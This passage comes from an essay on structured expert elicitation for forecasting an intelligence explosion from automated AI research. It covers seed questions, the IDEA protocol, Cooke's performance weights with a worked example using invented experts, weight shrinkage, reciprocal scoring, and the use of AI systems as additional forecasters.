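The reports would have to be frequent, because an annual one might arrive too late. On the central figures that Chan and colleagues use for progress after full automation, the first four doublings of software quality would take just over a year, and progress would then be about three times as fast. Someone independent should also decide whether a warning has been triggered. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with Anthropic that its July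 models posed little risk of catastrophe, but finds it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

Smaller changes of pace can be scored too. Early in 2026, the forum post *METR Time Horizons* estimated that horizons were growing about tenfold a year, up from about threefold before 2024. It predicted that growth would slow again in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning, in which models learn from the results of their own attempts, took up a sizeable share of spending on computing power. Newsroom America reports that METR's November update found some abilities still improving exponentially. That doesn't settle the prediction, because growth can slow and still be exponential, and the prediction has a year left to run. Questions like this test whether someone can foresee a change in a trend, which most benchmark questions don't.

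Experts can also be scored on their forecasts of the steps that would lead to an explosion. *Updates from METR report* (2026), by Tom Davidson of Forethought, divides the feedback loop into three stages: better models provide more research labour, more labour increases total research effort, and more effort produces better models. Davidson concludes from METR's study of Anthropic that the first stage is much stronger than he had thought. He changed his mind less about the second, because a shortage of computing power for experiments could still limit progress later. But he thinks a roughly twofold speed-up from extra labour rules out the strongest version of that argument, which some economists had endorsed. An expert who had predicted that a shortage of computing power would prevent any such speed-up should lose points, even though the explosion itself remains untested.

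One disagreement about the second stage is already close to a seed question. It concerns how many times faster researchers would have to work for overall AI progress to double in speed. A guess in METR's July note is about 3.5. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* gives about 5, and about 8 for the AI Futures Project's model. Anthropic's statement that the speed-up would have to be roughly ten times what it had observed implies about 40.

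These estimates don't all define the researchers' speed-up in the same way, but they can be turned into rough predictions. If overall progress rises with a fixed power of that speed-up, and a trial finds that researchers work four times as fast with AI, progress should be 2.2, 1.8, 1.6 or 1.3 times as fast, depending on which estimate is right. METR's figures for the acceleration at Anthropic range from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on the method, so they are compatible with all four predictions. This question could separate the experts only with better measurements.

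## A worked design for a calibrated survey

An organiser who began in January 2027 could publish equally weighted forecasts that spring and performance weights by the end of the year. One workable design has two separate panels of 12 experts each, 20 seed questions that resolve over four quarters, and a short list of target questions about automated AI research.

The steps come from the IDEA protocol ("investigate, discuss, estimate, aggregate"), which Australian researchers developed for questions about biosecurity. *A Practical Guide to Structured Expert Elicitation using the IDEA Protocol*, by Hemming, Burgman and colleagues, describes how experts research the questions and answer privately, discuss one another's answers, and then privately answer again. The analyst combines the second answers mathematically. The discussion is only for clearing up misunderstandings and sharing evidence,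 so the experts don't have to agree.

### Whom to invite

Each panel has three researchers from AI companies, three from universities, three economists and three forecasters. The organiser publishes the entry requirements before inviting anyone. Researchers might need two years of technical work on AI, economists a paper on growth or automation, and forecasters a public record of at least 100 scored questions. These requirements are deliberately modest, following the advice of Hemming and colleagues that experts mainly need to understand the questions. To avoid choosing friends, the organiser draws names at random from a list of qualified people and reports how many in each group declined.

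The organiser also records everyone's citations, employers and financial interests in AI companies. These don't affect who gets in, but the analyst needs them to calculate reputation weights and to compare company staff with outsiders.

Busy experts may refuse to take a test. Only one of 124 people refused in the workshops on peer ratings, but they had already agreed to attend a meeting, and this survey would take perhaps ten hours over six weeks. *The Forecasting Proficiency Test* describes a one-hour alternative that explains 75% of the variance in people's accuracy across many kinds of events, but a commentary with the same title notes that an earlier version was better at spotting the worst forecasters than the best. A panel of AI researchers probably contains few of the worst forecasters, and the test doesn't measure knowledge of AI research. It would be better to let people who refuse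 the seed questions answer only the target questions. The organiser can report their forecasts separately, which would also show whether people who refuse tests tend to hold a particular opinion.

A simpler survey of more people might produce an equally weighted forecast that is just as good. Hemming and colleagues cite evidence that accuracy improves little beyond 6 to 12 people, though a large sample represents a profession better. But without seed questions, nobody can tell whether the respondents are calibrated. The simpler survey may not be cheaper, either. Paying 24 experts $2,000 each, LEAP's rate for a year, would cost $48,000. AI Impacts offered each of its respondents $50 in 2023, or about $139,000 in total if all 2,778 accepted. The small panels would need far more staff time per person, so an organiser might ask LEAP to host the study and put the same target questions to its whole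 panel.

### Target questions that mean the same to everyone

The main target question is: "If AI research is fully automated by the end of 2030, what is the probability that AI progress will run at ten times its earlier pace, for at least three months, within two years of full automation?" The organiser defines three terms:

- **Full automation:** a leading AI company could dismiss all its technical research staff and lose less than a quarter of its speed. This is close to the definition Ajeya Cotra used.
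- **AI progress:** the fall in the computing power needed to train a model to a fixed set of benchmark scores. A company can't meet this definition just by buying more chips.
- **Earlier pace:** the average rate in 2024 and 2025. If training efficiency tripled each year in that period, ten times the pace would mean tripling about every five weeks.

Experts also give the probability of full automation by the end of 2027, 2030, 2035 and 2050, and the probability that it never happens. In a separate question, they give the probability of a tenfold pace by 2030 without full automation, because an explosion could begin while people still do some of the research.

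Each expert gives 5th, 50th and 95th percentiles for the fastest three-month pace in the two years after automation. These percentiles help to catch inconsistent answers. For example, a 95th percentile of eight times the earlier pace contradicts a 20% chance of a tenfold pace.

Changing the wording moved forecast dates by 17 years in the AI Impacts survey, so the organiser asks about automation twice, once with fixed years and once with fixed probabilities. If an expert's two sets of answers don't match, the organiser points this out and the expert decides which to change.

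A regulator could easily misread the conditional answers. Karger, Monrad and colleagues (2021) explain the problem in *Reciprocal Scoring* with an example from the COVID-19 pandemic. A forecaster who thinks masks save lives may still predict more deaths if the government requires them than if it doesn't, because governments are more likely to require masks when many people are dying. Similarly, full automation by 2030 is more likely if AI is already improving quickly. A 30% chance of an explosion after automation by 2030 therefore doesn't mean that delaying automation would remove a 30% risk.

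If the regulator wants to know what a policy would achieve, the organiser has to ask about it directly. Karger and colleagues recommend asking for two forecasts, one as things stand and one that assumes the policy takes effect immediately and nothing else changes. The difference between the two is the forecaster's estimate of the policy's effect.

### Two rounds of private answers

Before inviting anyone, the organiser registers the seed questions, the sources that will settle them, the scoring formula, the treatment of missing answers and the list of results to publish. Otherwise, an analyst who had seen the scores could drop an inconvenient seed question or change a cut-off until the result looked right.

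Hemming and colleagues allow between two weeks and four months for preparation, during which at least two specialists check the draft questions. Training can be short, since a 45-minute course improved accuracy in the IARPA tournament. The experts then practise on questions that resolve within days, such as ones about the weather.

The experts have about two weeks for the first round. For each quantity, they give the lowest plausible value, the highest, a best guess, and how confident they are that the true value lies between the first two. Hemming, Hanea and colleagues (2020), in *Weighting and aggregating expert ecological judgments*, report that this format reduces overconfidence compared with asking for fixed percentiles.

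The analyst converts the answers to 90% ranges by stretching or shrinking each side in proportion. Suppose an expert's best guess for a benchmark score is 60, with a lowest value of 50, a highest of 75 and 70% confidence. The new limits are

60 − 10 × (90/70) ≈ 47

60 + 15 × (90/70) ≈ 79

The analyst can then use 47, 60 and 79 as the 5th, 50th and 95th percentiles in Cooke's formula. The conversion is rough, so the analyst shows the numbers to the expert, who can correct them in the second round.

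Hemming and colleagues advise against giving out background data before the first round because people anchor on it. LEAP's outdated starting figure for AI use at work is an example of the harm this can do.

The discussion takes place online under codenames. A facilitator shows everyone's answers on a chart and asks what could make the true value very high or very low. In one example in the guide, experts estimated the density of starfish on a coral reef. All but one gave 0.50 or less, but the remaining answer was so high that the group's average was 10.16. After the discussion, three experts changed their answers, including the outlier, and the average fell to 0.32, much closer to the true value of 0.14.

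People may recognise one another despite the codenames, so the second answers must also be private. Hanea and colleagues explain that this protects people from dominant group members and from pressure to conform. The analyst scores the second answers to the seed questions because the second answers to the target questions go into the pool. If the discussion makes everyone's seed forecasts nearly identical, there will be little difference in skill to measure, and equal weights will do almost as well as weights based on the scores.

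AI companies might coach their staff or insist on approving their answers. The organiser can invite people directly rather than through their employers, and ask them to declare any instructions they received. But the seed questions don't protect against coaching, because an employee could answer them honestly, earn a high weight, and then give the company's preferred answer to the target question, which nobody can check in time. The organiser should therefore also publish a version of the results that excludes company staff.

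### Six invented experts, three weightings

This example shows the calculation for six experts, using invented numbers. L is a famous research director at an AI company and M is an engineer at another. N is a well-known computer science professor, P a young university researcher, Q an economist and R a professional forecaster. The last column is the product of the two probabilities before it.

| Expert | Citations | Full automation by 2030 | Tenfold pace if automated | Both |
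|---|---|---|---|---|
| L | 60,000 | 80% | 50% | 40% |
| M | 400 | 70% | 20% | 14% |
| N | 30,000 | 40% | 25% | 10% |
| P | 1,600 | 50% | 40% | 20% |
| Q | 8,000 | 50% | 4% | 2% |
| R | 0 | 30% | 10% | 3% |

The next table shows the scores for their answers to 20 seed questions under Cooke's formula. The formula has no cut-off here because the version without one did best in Calleo's simulations.

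| Expert | True values in each bin | Calibration | Informativeness | Product | Performance weight | Reputation weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| L | 2, 5, 8, 5 | 0.011 | 2.0 | 0.022 | 0.9% | 60% |
| M | 1, 8, 9, 2 | 0.83 | 1.2 | 0.996 | 41.8% | 0.4% |
| N | 0, 6, 10, 4 | 0.040 | 1.5 | 0.060 | 2.5% | 30% |
| P | 1, 6, 10, 3 | 0.28 | 1.3 | 0.364 | 15.3% | 1.6% |
| Q | 1, 7, 9, 3 | 0.38 | 1.0 | 0.380 | 16.0% | 8% |
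| R | 2, 8, 8, 2 | 0.62 | 0.9 | 0.558 | 23.4% | 0% |

The reputation weights are proportional to citations. Under equal weights, everyone gets 16.7%.

To pool the forecasts, the analyst averages the "automation" column and the "both" column, then divides the second average by the first to get the chance of a tenfold pace after automation. With equal weights, the averages are 53.3% and 14.8%, which gives 27.8%. Averaging the experts' conditional probabilities directly would give 24.8%. The pool should use the higher figure because, if automation happens by 2030, the experts who thought it likely deserve more weight.

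| Weighting | Automation by 2030 | Both | Tenfold pace if automated | "Both" when any one expert is dropped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal | 53% | 14.8% | 28% | 9.8% to 17.4% |
| Reputation | 65% | 27.5% | 42% | 8.8% to 35.1% |
| Performance | 54% | 10.6% | 20% | 8.1% to 12.9% |
| Performance, shrunk toward equal | 53% | 13.4% | 25% | 10.0% to 15.8% |

The reputation-weighted result depends heavily on L. Without L, it falls from 27.5% to 8.8%, the lowest figure under those weights. Equal and performance weights produce nearly the same estimate for automation but differ more on what would follow.

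### Shrinking the weights when seeds are few

M has 42% of the performance weight on the strength of 20 questions. Because so few seeds can't measure skill precisely, the last row of the table moves the weights part of the way back to equal:

final weight = *k* × performance weight + (1 − *k*) × equal weight

*k* = *n* / (*n* + 20)

Here *n* is the effective number of seeds. If the 20 seeds are worth ten independent ones, *k* is one-third and M's weight falls to 25%. With 40 effective seeds, *k* would be two-thirds. The 20 in the formula is a judgement based on the earlier example, where two experts had fairly similar skill and estimated weights beat equal ones only with more than 20 seeds. The organiser has to register the 20 in advance.

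In a linear pool, shrinking the weights by a given fraction moves the forecast by the same fraction, so readers who prefer a different *k* can calculate their own forecast from the published results. Here, the shrunk forecast of 13.4% is a third of the way from 14.8% to 10.6%.

Statisticians have used the idea for decades. *A Bayesian Framework for Combining Valuation Estimates* (2007) describes a 1986 version by Clemen and Winkler, and *No-Regret Forecasting with Egalitarian Committees* (2021) describes a 2019 version by Diebold and Shin. *A Kernel Score Perspective on Forecast Disagreement and the Linear Pool* calls equal skill a plausible default when forecasters have short track records.

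Dharmarathne, Nane and colleagues (2023), in *Shrinking the Variance in Experts’ “Classical” Weights Used in Expert Judgment Aggregation*, shrink some experts' weights more than others. If an expert's weight is *w* and the panel's average, adjusted for reliability, is *μ*, the new weight is

*M* × *w* + (1 − *M*) × *μ*, where *M* = *τ*² / (*τ*² + *σ*²)

The variance *σ*² measures how much an expert's weight changes between sets of seed questions, and *τ*² measures how much the experts' underlying weights differ. An expert's weight therefore moves closer to the average the more it changes between sets.

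In most of 49 Delft studies, Dharmarathne and colleagues' shrunk weights based on sets of seven seed questions gave pools about as well calibrated as ordinary weights based on the full set, usually about ten. But they drew the sets of seven from the same seed questions on which they scored the pools. Only two studies had enough seed questions for their main test on separate questions. Shrinking raised the pool's calibration score from 0.750 to 0.759 in one and lowered it from 0.015 to 0.004 in the other. They call this inconclusive. The case for shrinking rests mainly on theory, and the simpler formula is easier for a regulator to check.

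### What to publish, and when

The organiser publishes all four results side by side, with every individual forecast and the full pooled distributions. Averages alone would hide the disagreement between L, who gives an explosion after automation a 50% chance, and Q, who gives it 4%. The organiser should also publish the two panels' results separately, because if two panels chosen in the same way reach very different answers, a third would probably differ as well.

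For the out-of-sample test, the analyst sets the weights using seed questions from three quarters and tests them on those from the fourth, then repeats this with each quarter held out in turn. The registered plan can specify that the headline result reverts to equal weights if performance weights fail this test. Hemming and colleagues applied Cooke's method to 58 experts in eight groups, who had forecast 13 quantities on the Great Barrier Reef, and found that performance weighting was not guaranteed to help. Averaging percentiles, the usual last step in IDEA, produced a median score of 0.14 across the groups, against 0.41 for an equally weighted linear pool. Some performance-weighted pools scored higher, but they were tested on the same questions used to set their weights.

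The analyst should also show what happens when any one seed is dropped. Suppose AI did so well on one benchmark that the result fell in the top bin for everyone except M, for whom it fell in the bin below. Without that seed, M's performance weight drops from 42% to 28% and P's rises from 15% to 22%, but the pooled forecast rises only from 10.6% to 10.9%. In this case, a regulator could have some confidence in the pooled forecast but not in the ranking of the experts.

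Low scores may embarrass people, especially famous ones. In the reef study, 35 of the 58 experts scored below 0.05, so the organiser can tell participants beforehand that low scores are common. One extra miss cut an expert's score from 0.93, the highest possible with 13 questions, to 0.53. Each person receives their own score privately, and the public report uses codenames. The report should also give citation counts in broad bands, because an exact count could identify someone. Independent reviewers can check the full data under a confidentiality agreement.

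The analyst can publish the equally weighted and reputation-weighted results within weeks of the second round, then add provisional performance weights after each quarter. The experts update their target forecasts at the end of the year. Waiting for the final weights before publishing anything would be a mistake, because if Lifland and colleagues are right about 2027, AI could automate AI research before the last seed question resolves.

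### Rewarding forecasts that nobody can check

Prizes for accuracy on the seed questions give experts no reason to work hard on the target questions. *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* (2022) recommends reciprocal scoring, in which forecasters predict what other skilled forecasters will say. Karger and colleagues divide people into two groups that can't communicate with each other, and each person earns more the closer their forecast is to the other group's median.

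If everyone expects the others to research the question carefully, the best way to match them is to do the same. But the scheme can also reward laziness, because if everyone expects the others to answer zero, answering zero wins the prize. Karger and colleagues show that one person known to make an honest effort can rule this out if the others expect careful research to lead everyone to the same answer, but experts on an intelligence explosion don't expect it to.

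The danger of conformity can be put in a formula. Suppose a forecaster cares about the truth with strength *α* and about the prize with strength *π*. In the model used by Karger and colleagues, her best answer is

(*α* × her own estimate + *π* × the answer she expects from the others) / (*α* + *π*)

If an expert has no reason to think the other panel sees things differently, she expects it to give the same estimate as hers, and she reports what she believes. But if she believes 40%, expects the other panel to say 10%, and cares three times as much about the prize as about the truth, her best report is 17.5%, so the prize would reward a lone expert for understating a justified warning.

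Karger and colleagues suggest using large teams so that private information spreads. If each of 50 people on the other team has an independent 10% chance of finding an obscure article, the chance that they all miss it is only 0.5%. This doesn't work for confidential data inside an AI company.

They tested the method on 1,284 people recruited online, who forecast ten quantities such as oil prices and COVID-19 cases about four weeks ahead. People who expected reciprocal scoring were as accurate in their median forecasts as people who expected to be scored on the outcomes, and both groups beat a control group with no reward for accuracy. On full distributions, reciprocal scoring did slightly but significantly worse (*p* = 0.03). The test was also favourable to the method because participants had to predict the answers of a panel of superforecasters rather than people like themselves. According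 to *Mechanisms for belief elicitation without ground truth* (2024), this makes the experiment closer to a test of a different method, in which a trusted estimate stands in for the outcome.

In a second study, two teams of experienced forecasters estimated US deaths from COVID-19 under various policies. The teams ranked the policies similarly, with a correlation of 0.83, but their combined median forecast for 2021 was far too low. In August 2020 they forecast about 110,000 deaths, and the actual number had already reached 317,000 by the end of September 2021. Seven of the 19 people who answered a follow-up survey admitted that they had sometimes reported something other than their exact belief, though the difference averaged only about 15%.

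An analyst could also measure skill without waiting for outcomes by using predictions of other people's answers. *Psychometric Measurement of Forecasters Using the Wisdom of Crowds* found in a study of 894 people that such measures identified good forecasters more efficiently than scores based on outcomes. This makes sense when the crowd is roughly right, because luck affects its average less than it affects a single outcome. But forecasters have repeatedly underestimated AI. LEAP's median expert expected a best score of 14% on the hard programming problems, so anyone who correctly predicted 50% would have looked like a poor forecaster compared with the crowd.

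Weights of this kind could change the result a lot. In the 2022 tournament, according to *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk*, the fifth of experts who were best at predicting others' forecasts put the risk of human extinction by 2100 at 1.1%, while the worst fifth put it at 32%.

A safer design separates the two tasks. Each expert first states what they believe, with no prize attached, and then predicts the other panel's median for a small prize. The prediction doesn't affect the weights, but the prize gives experts a reason to learn the other side's arguments, and the prediction shows whether an outlier knows that most people disagree.

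### AI systems as extra forecasters

The organiser could also put the questions to AI systems, which may now forecast as well as the best people. The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported in July 2026 that several systems were statistically level with superforecasters on its benchmark. The top system, from the company Cassi AI, ranked above the superforecasters' median on questions from prediction markets and forecasting sites. But the superforecasters last made forecasts for the benchmark in 2024, so the comparison relies on statistical extrapolation.

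Metaculus compared a team of ten professional forecasters with a team of the ten best bots on the same 99 questions between January and April 2026. The professionals won by an average of 1.25 points per question, which could easily be due to chance. The score is 100 times the natural logarithm of the professionals' probability for the actual outcome divided by the bots' probability. A gap of 1.25 points is like giving that outcome 50.6% instead of 50%. In the second quarter of 2025 the gap was 20 points, which is like giving it 61% instead of 50%. Individually, though, nine of the ten professionals beat every bot.

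Both results are consistent with AI being about level with groups of top human forecasters by mid-2026, even though they seem to conflict. ForecastBench includes many questions generated automatically from economic and other data, where looking up past figures helps a lot, and its human forecasts are old. Metaculus used live forecasts from people who could discuss the questions with one another, but its 99 questions are too few to detect a small difference. The bots closed most of a 20-point gap in about a year, so either result could soon be out of date.

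An AI system can answer hundreds of seed questions cheaply, so an analyst can measure its calibration much more precisely than a human expert's. The questions must be about the future, because the system may have learned the outcomes of past events in training. The organiser should also record the exact version of the system, since an updated one is in effect a new forecaster with no track record.

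The AI forecasts belong in a separate row of the results, outside the human pool. Ten systems built on similar models may all make the same mistake, and counting them as ten experts would give that mistake far too much weight. Their makers also have a financial interest in what people believe about AI progress. As with human superforecasters, a good record on elections and oil prices is only indirect evidence of skill at forecasting an intelligence explosion.

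Experts will probably consult AI systems whether or not the organiser allows it, so permitting it and asking each expert which system they used is more practical than banning it. If 20 of the 24 experts asked the same system, the survey contains much less information than 24 independent forecasts would.
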